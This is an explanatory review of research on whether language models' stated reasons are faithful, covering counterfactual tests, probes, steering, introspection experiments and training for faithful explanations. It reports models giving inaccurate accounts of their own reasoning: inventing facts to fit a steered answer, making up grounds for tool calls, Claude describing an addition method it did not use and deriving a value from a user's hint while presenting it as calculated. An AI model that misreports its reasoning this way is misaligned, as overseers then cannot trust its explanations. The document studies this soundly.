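A counterfactual test can mislead when an edit fails to remove the information it targets. One medical question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, is anorexic, insists she is fat and refuses hospital meals. Removing the word "anorexic" barely changed any model's choice of treatment, although the models always cited the eating disorder in their explanations. Matton and colleagues suspect that the edit didn't remove the disorder because the models inferred it from the other details. Replacing information is safer than deleting it, because the model then has a new value to use and less reason to guess.

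Edits can also change too much. When the researchers checked 50 rewritten questions from each set by hand, they found errors in 6 percent of the social bias questions and 10 percent of the medical ones. In the drug question, GPT-4o was supposed to change only race but also changed gender. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for images, which removes an object and checks whether the model's answer changes and its explanation mentions the object. A check of 141 examples found that the edit and its description were correct in 88 percent. The automatic judgment of whether the explanation mentioned the change was correct in 92 percent. Errors of this size have little effect on an average over thousands of cases but could easily make the verdict on a single explanation wrong.

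Side effects that nobody notices are harder to deal with. Suppose a language model rewrites customers' letters to remove complaints about unfairness, and corrects their spelling as it goes. If the assistant is more generous to people who spell well, the comparison with the original letters mixes the two influences. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a neat way around this while studying reward models. They rewrite the text a second time to put the feature back, then compare the two rewritten versions:

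effect = score(feature removed, then restored) − score(feature removed)

Both versions now have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out. This works if the rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and those side effects don't change how much the feature matters. A rewriter that corrected spelling only when removing a complaint would still bias the result.

### Does the explanation help a reader predict?

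Another kind of test doesn't change the causes, but measures whether an explanation improves simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict what a model will do. If an explanation correctly reports why the model acted, a reader who has it should predict the model's behaviour on new cases better than a reader who doesn't. Someone who believed the refund assistant's explanation about fairness would expect it to refuse the same claim at 180 dollars, and would usually be wrong.

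Early versions of this test asked readers to predict the same decision that the explanation was about. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, pointed out that an explanation can help with this merely by giving away the answer. "Paying this would be unfair" reveals that the assistant refused, even if it reveals nothing about why. Their correction divides the explanations into those from which a reader can work out the answer without seeing the case, and those from which a reader can't. For each group, they calculate

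gain = accuracy with the case and the explanation − accuracy with the case alone

and then average the two gains, giving each group equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations give away the decision and raise accuracy from 60 to 100 percent, while the other 10 leave it at 60. The plain average gain is 36 points, but the corrected one is 20. The correction reduces the credit for giving away the answer without removing it entirely, and a small group can make the result unstable.

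Asking about a different case mostly avoids the problem. In the design that Mayne and colleagues used, an observer model sees a case and the decision, then predicts the decision on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. Their measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the result is 0.3. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features, drawn mainly from real records, such as those of hospital patients or employees, rather than edited cases. This avoids patients whose details make no medical sense, a problem the researchers found when they tried the *Walk the Talk?* method on cancer records. But when two features differ, the test can't show which of them changed the decision.

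Explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. They removed 43 percent of observers' errors about diabetes diagnoses but only 6 percent for dilemmas about whom a car should hit. This is discouraging for labels such as "fairness", because models most naturally cite values in moral dilemmas, though the result comes from one rather artificial set of dilemmas.

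Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so no explanation could have removed every error. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly to estimate the best possible result, which an observer would get by always knowing the model's most likely answer. That result was 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for a Gemma model, while the real explanations achieved about 35 percent for each. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

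Explanations also help people predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed volunteers and judge models a yes-or-no question with a model's answer, then asked how the model would answer a variant. For example, a variant of "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might specify a sports car. Both groups predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation. The gain was about 30 points for a weak judge model but 15 for a stronger one, which was already better at predicting without help. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how well the reader could already predict the model's answers. Justifications that the model wrote after answering helped slightly more than its chains of thought.

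A false explanation can pass this test if the reason it gives usually accompanies the real one. Suppose nearly all of the shop's expensive claims lack a receipt, and the assistant acts on the amount but cites "no receipt" each time. Readers would still predict most of its decisions correctly. To expose the mistake, the manager would have to include expensive claims with receipts and cheap ones without. Real records may contain few of these, so it helps to use edited cases too.

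### Could an outsider have given the same reason?

An accurate explanation may not be evidence of self-knowledge. To test for self-knowledge, the manager can show a second model only the files and the decisions and ask it to label the reasons. If the assistant and the second model each agree with the manager's labels in 90 of 100 files, the assistant's agreement is no evidence that it knows anything special about itself. Nisbett and Wilson compared people with observers for the same purpose.

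The assistant's labels can be correct even if they do no better than the observer's, because an observer might correctly guess that the shop refused a claim for lack of a receipt. The most informative files are those where the two disagree. The manager can run a counterfactual test on those files and see whose labels are right more often.

When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with ones from other models, the replacements provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit of the originals. Another competent model, given only the case and the answer, could therefore provide most of what readers gained.

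Even the small remaining advantage may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves. Once the researchers accounted for this, models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. The outside explanations in Mayne's experiment all came from different model families. A closely related model would be a tougher comparison, since it might explain the decision equally well just by thinking in a similar way.

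Simple programs can also serve as observers. In one experiment on self-knowledge, a model had to classify its own reaction to a prompt that contradicted something it knew, such as one giving Rome as the capital of France. Measurements inside the model determined the correct category, so success looked like a sign of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a basic classifier on only the model's initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier chose the right category at least as often as the models had, scoring 50 percent against 46 for one model and 57 against 48 for another. The task therefore didn't require introspection, though the models might still have been introspecting.

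*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that models can have special access to themselves for some tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. In one study it cites, models were no better at estimating their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than at estimating the temperature of other models.

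### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

When a model writes a chain of thought, researchers can edit the reasoning instead of the case. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short in some experiments, and in others inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning.

In one of their problems, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. The researchers changed the 24 in the model's reasoning to 20. The model carried the mistake forward to get 6 percent and chose a wrong option, so the written steps were affecting its answer.

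Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. Its chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, and reworded it, which didn't reduce accuracy. These results suggest that the model wasn't using the extra text for hidden calculation or encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

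An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the reasoning was false. A model that already knows a school science fact can give the right answer whatever happens to its reasoning, and the reasoning may still describe correctly why the answer is right. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one, probably because it needed the reasoning more. The tests therefore partly measure how hard a question is for the model. An inserted mistake may also look so odd that the model reacts to the oddness. *LIFT* (2025) uses truncation partly to avoid that problem, and measures how much less probable the answer becomes instead of waiting for it to change:

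log p(answer | question, full reasoning) − log p(answer | question, reasoning before step *i*)

These percentages come from a model built before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, but researchers still use both tests. Neither test checks whether a label names the cause. An assistant would pass both if its reasoning about fairness led to its refusals, even if it reasoned about fairness only when a claim was large.

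### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanations are faithful, because they compare the model's outputs only with each other. A model could use entirely separate internal processes to answer and to explain, and still produce outputs that agree. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which is a problem if the tests are all supposed to measure the same thing. Their own test estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates. They consider it a consistency test too, though slightly closer to the model's workings.

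Researchers can check such tests properly only if they know a model's real reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different false beliefs that lead to the same answer. For example, one copy is taught that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both deny that she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is the true reason for only the first copy. For that copy, a good test should score the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation. All seven tests they tried, including Lanham's, often did no better than chance. Tests with graded scores did better than pass-or-fail tests.

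That result counts against the tests they tried, but it doesn't discredit every counterfactual test. The researchers mostly wrote the explanations themselves, put the false beliefs in the prompt and used fairly small models. Their version of the counterfactual test inserted random adjectives and adverbs and checked whether the explanation mentioned them. It didn't change anything a sensible explanation would discuss, such as the amount that the manager changed.

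The objection about consistency also applies less to the manager's result, because that result shows what caused the assistant's decisions and not just whether its statements agree. The assistant paid 92 claims because the amount was lower. If its explanations had cited the amount, they would have been faithful, but the manager still wouldn't know how the assistant had arrived at them. It might have used the amount to write the explanation, or it might have learned to write "over the limit" after every refusal.

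The manager could tell these apart by finding claims that the assistant refuses for another reason, such as a 180-dollar claim with no receipt. If the assistant still writes "over the limit", the phrase was only a habit. If it writes "no receipt", its explanations follow the cause in both situations, though they might still be wrong in a situation the manager hasn't tried.

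## What can a look inside the model add?

Editing the refund assistant's files can show that the amount caused its refusals, but not how the assistant came to write "fairness". Researchers who have a model's weights can examine and alter what happens between the request and the reply. They have found direct evidence that some models lean strongly toward an answer before they write any reasoning. They have also found that models have some access to what they were about to say, though not reliably.

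### Probes and steering

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every word as a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations, such as whether the model will answer yes or no. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to see how its behavior changes.

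Both can start from the same subtraction. Researchers record the activations *h* at one point in the text for many cases, and compare the averages for cases that ended in "yes" and in "no":

*v* = mean(*h* | yes) − mean(*h* | no)

The result, *v*, is a direction. It works as a probe because activations that line up with it predict a "yes". To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of it:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

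A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no".

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably read from the refund assistant's activations whether a customer wrote in French, since the assistant needs this information to reply in French. That doesn't mean French speakers get fewer refunds. The activations could likewise contain an accurate record of how the shop treated other customers without that record affecting the assistant's decision.

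A probe can also detect something other than what researchers think it detects. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave a small Qwen model puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at cases where its reasoning named a wrong candidate before the right one. Just before the model wrote the wrong name, a probe could identify that name 96.6 percent of the time. A similar probe for the final answer was right only 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it, so a probe that succeeds at that point may be detecting the next word rather than a decision. However, with another model, other questions and a different type of probe, Han and colleagues could read the final answer better than the next candidate.

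### Answers settled before the reasoning

Kyle Cox and two colleagues expanded the forum post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* into a 2026 workshop paper. They tested five fairly small models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes-or-no questions. The models wrote a chain of thought before each answer, but the researchers took the activations from the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the reasoning began. The answer came only after the reasoning, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the next word.

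The table shows results averaged over the five models. The decoding score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Question | Decoding score before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 |
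| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.91 | 9.4 |
| Does this follow from the description? | 0.75 | 9.7 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy. It did worst on the logic puzzles, where the models apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because the probe did well on them even though reasoning improved accuracy.

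The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it toward the wrong answer. An earlier abstract of the study, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that over 50 percent of the answers changed. The later paper says only that steering often changed the answer, and the rate depended on the model, the task and the strength of the push. Pushing in a random direction also changed up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the push disrupted the model so much that it could do no better than guess. But the answer direction changed more answers than random directions did for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the largest model of each family, which random pushes affected least.

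Some models made up facts to support the new answer. One stated that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another had said that "telling on people" was inappropriate, but after steering it called this whistleblowing and a "commendable action". Other models stated true facts and drew the wrong conclusion from them. One noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

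A judge model classified 200 of the steered replies. It found 47 with false facts that supported the answer, 40 with true facts that didn't support it, and 108 with both false facts and bad logic. It rated the other five as sound, presumably by mistake, since all the answers were wrong. The large number with both faults is a sign that steering often damaged the models' reasoning in general, as well as changing the answer.

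*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, found similar behaviour in three families of models. The models' activations at the end of each answer option encoded whether the model treated that option as correct. When the researchers steered the activations along this "correctness direction" to favour an option, the model made up a chain of thought to support it. Post hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics, much as Cox's probes did worst on logic puzzles.

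### Invented reasons for acting

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used the same approach to predict whether a model would call a tool such as a search engine or calculator, a decision AI agents make constantly. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of cases. In all four combinations, a probe predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning.

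At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether the steering encouraged or discouraged a tool call. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user said "play baby Shark", but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. After steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available function was for volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

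Two judge models classified what the steered models wrote. They agreed on how to classify 161 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented support, such as a default value or a wish that the user hadn't expressed. In another 48, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering had stopped a tool call, the model invented support in only 4 of 88 cases. In most of the 88, it wavered or deliberated at length. One possible reason is that a tool call needs specific inputs, which the model has to supply, whereas declining to act needs none.

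The written reasoning probably helped produce some of the changed decisions. On one test, steering toward a tool call changed 62 percent of Qwen's decisions when it reasoned first, but only 29 percent when it didn't. The researchers steered the model throughout its reasoning, so each altered sentence could influence the next. The reasoning could therefore have helped cause the tool call without mentioning the steering.

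*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in refusals. For most of the prompt, it was hard to tell from a model's activations whether it would refuse or comply. This became much easier near the end of the prompt, before any visible thinking. Allowing the model to think changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts. If the refund assistant works this way, it has largely settled on refusing before it writes about fairness. Its explanation could still be true, because concern for fairness might have produced the early decision.

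### Knowing the answer early

A model's explanation can be accurate even if a probe finds the answer before the model writes the explanation. One of Cox's questions describes someone talking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model could recognize the anachronism immediately, then correctly explain that iPhones didn't exist in 1945.

Steering helps separate this innocent case from rationalization because it changes which answer the model leans toward without changing the question. A model that derives its answer from the facts should tend to recover the right answer as it works through them. If it states true facts but gives an answer that contradicts them, those facts can't have led it to that answer. If it invents a fact to support the new answer, the answer appears to have come before the reasoning.

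Both results have other explanations. Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it straight to the wrong option without altering any earlier decision. Steering might also have changed what the model treated as true, and the model could then have reasoned faithfully from a false belief.

Cox and colleagues found some evidence that their directions represented general judgments. When they translated the directions into words, many of the results were meaningless, but "impossible" appeared for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social behaviour. If a model answers as it does because it classes an action as unacceptable, "it's unacceptable" is a faithful explanation, though a thin one. It is harder to see how a general sense of plausibility would make a model change Messi's sport to the one the question needed. The changed sport looks more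 like a reason made up to fit the answer.

An early answer can also change. On the anachronism questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2 to 14 percent of each model's answers, while replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52 to 78 percent. So the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach their answers, but they often followed misleading reasoning to a different answer.

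Cox and colleagues had less success with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Their probes did worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering barely changed its answers. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their own steering experiments because its architecture requires a different technique, so the steering method may explain the weak effect.

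Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that several families of reasoning models typically settle on an answer partway through their reasoning, often in a single step. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping once the model had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance. In these models, the early steps may be real working even though the later ones add nothing to the answer.

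### How Claude adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains a clear case of a model describing a familiar method when it had used a different process. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When researchers asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers traced the calculation and found two parallel pathways. One estimated the total, while the other computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. Claude had added the numbers without writing out any working, so its explanation had no written steps to describe.

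Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance. When the model gives a correct sum and says it carried the 1, that is the explanation people expect, and nothing in the reply would make a reader doubt it.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three other models, all mid-sized, that represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, a method that a person asked to explain a sum would be unlikely to mention. The researchers intervened in the models and confirmed that these representations affected the results.

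Anthropic also caught Claude working backwards from a hint. The problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't easily calculate, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude gave it as 0.8 to reach 4. Changing the hint would have shown that it influenced the answer, but the trace also showed where it entered the working, and that Claude derived 0.8 from the user's answer while presenting it as the result of a calculation.

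### A word the model didn't choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, found that models have some limited access to their own processing, although the addition example might suggest they have none.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically said it was an accident.

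In other runs, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The model then often accepted the word as its own and explained why it had come to mind. The explanation was made up, since the word was there only because Lindsey had inserted it. In the "bread" example, the model started to justify the word, then backed away from its explanation. In another example, it confidently gave a more plausible explanation.

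The written conversation was the same with and without the added pattern, so the change in the model's answer about whether it had meant the word must have come from its earlier activations, not from rereading the conversation and working out what it would probably have said. Adding a different word's pattern controlled for the disturbance itself, and adding the matching pattern only after the inserted reply didn't produce the effect. This suggests that the model was checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say.

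Such a record could help a model report what it intended without helping it report why. The refund assistant might correctly report that it had meant to refuse a claim, then make up the reason. Most people in Johansson and colleagues' experiment missed the swapped photographs, but the models usually denied intending the inserted word until Lindsey altered the evidence they relied on.

The effect was unreliable. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and found a clear effect only when he added the pattern in certain layers slightly past the middle of the model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most strongly, and some other models only weakly. In a separate experiment, the same two models noticed and named an added concept only about 20 percent of the time, even at the best settings. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", though he thinks introspection may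 improve in more capable models.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something had been added even when they couldn't reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". If a similar weakness affects explanations, a model might detect that something had influenced its decision but name a familiar value that had nothing to do with the decision.

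### Suppressing fairness

Engineers could combine these methods to test whether the refund assistant refuses claims for the reason it gives. They would first need to find its internal representation of fairness. One way is to collect claims that would be unfair to pay and others that would be fair, and subtract one group's average activations from the other's, as before. The two groups should have the same mix of amounts, receipts and refusals. Otherwise, the resulting direction might represent "expensive" or "refuse" instead.

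They would then take claims that the assistant refuses while citing fairness, and run them again with that direction removed. If *u* is the fairness direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

This removes only the part of the activations that lies along *u*. As a control, the engineers should also remove random directions, and check that the assistant still refuses claims for unrelated reasons, such as a missing receipt.

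The engineers need to measure the action and the stated reason separately. If the assistant pays a claim after the edit, it has no refusal left to explain, so its stated reason will change no matter what caused the original decision. The engineers can first record whether it pays, then insert the original refusal in a second run and ask for the reason. The edit may change the action, the stated reason, both or neither.

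| Decision to refuse | Stated reason | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Fairness contributes to both |
| Changes | Stays the same | Fairness affects the decision, but the explanation is a habit |
| Stays the same | Changes | Fairness affects only the explanation |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither depends on this representation, or the test missed it |

If both change, that is the best evidence that the citation is faithful. The evidence would be stronger still if the assistant began citing something else that was true of the claim, because a vague or garbled explanation could just mean that the edit had damaged its ability to write. Even that wouldn't show that fairness was the only cause of the refusals.

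If only the decision changes, "fairness" was an accurate reason for the original refusals, but the assistant would have given that reason even if it were false. A manager could rely on it for those claims and still be misled when the assistant refused something else. This outcome is the easiest to overlook because the reason is correct in every case the engineers started with.

If only the stated reason changes, the explanation looks like post hoc rationalization: the assistant uses its representation of fairness to write a suitable explanation, while something else decides the claim. As with the edited files, the engineers should repeat the test on smaller claims, in case the amount was masking a real effect of fairness. They should also check that the edited assistant can still discuss fairness in other conversations. If it can't, it may have stopped citing fairness only because it could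 no longer produce the word.

If neither changes, the citation may be pure label-fitting. But the assistant could also have a second representation of fairness that the edit left intact, or one too complex for a single direction to capture. To find out how much the test misses, the engineers could train a copy of the assistant to decide by fairness and check whether the edit changes its decisions. Han and colleagues similarly planted known signals to see whether their probe would find them.

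The result of this test would not yet be conclusive. A direction that separates fair from unfair claims may also carry other information, and removing it can put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. Han and colleagues' attempt at steering failed the checks they had set for it. Tracing the calculation in more detail would help, but Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of what Claude computed, even on short prompts. It took people a few hours to understand what the method did capture for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a refund file could be much longer. The shop would also need access to the assistant's activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

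## Can training make stated reasons accurate?

Once the shop's manager has measured what drives the refund assistant's decisions, developers can use the measurements as training data. They can run a counterfactual test on the model and train it to state the result, instead of training it on reasons that human annotators wrote. For the 240-dollar coat, the target would be "I would have paid if the claim had been for 180 dollars".

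The loss can keep the same form as before, −log p(*r* | *x*, *a*), but the reason *r* now depends on what caused the model to choose the action. Two assistants that refuse the same claims for different reasons would get different targets, so neither could reach a low loss by giving the reason people expect. Researchers have tried several versions of this training since 2025. Models became much more accurate about the kinds of cause they were trained to report, but their accuracy improved less reliably on other kinds. It is often unclear whether the models were reporting on themselves or had learned a better theory of how similar models behave.

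### Planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted a model's reasons so that they wouldn't have to discover them. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and described each option by five features, such as ceiling height. For each shopper, they weighted each feature with a random number between −100 and 100. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per shopper. The weights never appeared in the training data, but the models' later choices followed them closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

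The researchers asked the models how heavily each feature counted, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. They then trained the models on the correct numbers for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they asked about new shoppers, for whom the models had only their own assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The table shows how well the reported weights matched the weights that the models' choices revealed.

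| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training on reports too | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Their own assumptions, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Their own assumptions, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the second and third rows, because nobody could guess that this Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the first row shows that the original models didn't. The last two rows are more ambiguous, because a model's own assumptions about cereal probably are mostly common sense. Training might have taught the model a better theory of what models assume, or just how to use the scale.

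Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training on choices may have given a model a preference and, separately, a tendency to state the matching number. The forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this problem causal bypassing. It occurs when researchers change a model and the model then reports the change accurately, but the internal state it describes doesn't cause the report.

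Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a connection between preferences and reports in open-weight models. They repeated the training on choices with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. In a further run with that model, its choices became accurate long before its reports did. Early in training, its choices correlated 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report anything.

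By then, the preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers, perhaps where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them. As evidence, a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its preferences poorly did much better when the researchers let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. This is some evidence that accurate reports and choices had a common cause. But all the accurate models were built on the later version of the large model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the gap in overlap might be due to some other difference between the two versions.

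### Self-knowledge or a good theory

A more direct control is to train a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour and ask both to predict what the first will do. If the second does equally well, the first model's success shows only that it has a good theory of its own behaviour, like Nisbett and Wilson's participants. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. In another study it covers, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

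Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's models could have succeeded by simulating themselves, working out their answer to the imagined question and then describing it. They don't count this as introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as states. A shop has less reason to require strong introspection, because if its assistant correctly works out that it would have paid a 180-dollar claim, the customer has learned something true about the refusal.

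### Learning from experiments on the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) included this control in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They tested one model, then trained several models on the results, one of them a copy of the tested model. In the test closest to everyday explanations, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing the hint changed the answer, and to what. In a second test, they replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence and recorded the effect on the model's next word.

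| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint (percent correct) | Effect of replacing activations (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83 | 64 |

Both models learned from the same kind of data, so the 25-point gap on hints suggests that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. But training gave even the other model most of the improvement, and a close relative of Qwen3-8B might have narrowed the gap further. In a third task, describing what makes particular internal features active, an earlier version of the tested Llama model did about as well as a copy of the tested model, scoring 77.0 against 76.2 out of 100. A much larger Llama model did worse. The advantage in this task came from having similar internals, which related models share.

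Li and colleagues left the tested model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. If a developer instead wants a model to explain itself, training changes the thing it has to explain, and measurements taken beforehand go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, turned this nuisance into a test. They measured Qwen3-8B's behaviour once, then trained it with the loss

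−log p(*e* | *q*) + λ D(*p*₀ ‖ *p*)

Here *q* is a question such as "if the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", and *e* is the measured result. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, *p*₀. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, so the correct explanation of the new model sometimes differed from the one in the training data.

In those cases, the explanations matched the new model 79 percent of the time on questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgments that depended on whether the user was telling the story, and 63 percent on refusals that depended on the user's stated role. If the model had only learned a theory of its earlier self, its explanations would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour hadn't simply become easier for any outside model to predict. Without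 the penalty, behaviour drifted further and explanations matched the old model better than the new one, so the model was again fitting its labels, even though they had once been true.

A stricter test changes a cause inside the model but not the text, so that someone reading only the text can't detect the change. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with small models they had trained to report the activity of single neurons. After ordinary training, the reports matched the real values well on new text. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value, the reports mostly didn't match the new one, and for neurons in late layers they were no better than chance. The models had learned to infer the usual value from the surrounding words.

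The researchers then added training examples in which they had replaced the value and the correct report was the new value. This fixed much of the problem and also made reports on ordinary values more accurate, especially for unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers that the model hadn't practised on. A neuron's activity is far simpler than a reason for refusing a refund, but the experiment is still a warning that reports can be accurate on every natural case without having any connection to what they describe.

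### Admitting that a hint mattered

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They added cues to questions, such as the user's own opinion or a leaked answer key. A second model read the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. Training rewarded the reasoning if the prediction was right. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say plainly that the cue had influenced its answer, and training favoured the rewritten version over the original.

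In one example, a wife ate the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it, and the user thought this was no big deal. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed without mentioning the user's opinion as an influence. After training, it reasoned that most people would call the act unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view. It gave the same answer as before, so the training had made it more open about deferring to the user but no less deferential.

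On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of cases the simulator caught in which a cue changed the answer from 12 to 87 percent. After training, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. Telling models to be faithful or to reason at greater length helped much less. Training also helped with six cues that the researchers had kept out of the training data. For a large Qwen model, a combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms on those cues rose from 35 to 70 percent.

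The improvement was smaller for cues against an option, such as a code comment marking it incorrect, where the same score rose only from 53 to 57 percent. When the researchers replaced cues with more general changes, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one, simulators improved by only about 2 points. Training on either kind of change didn't help with the other.

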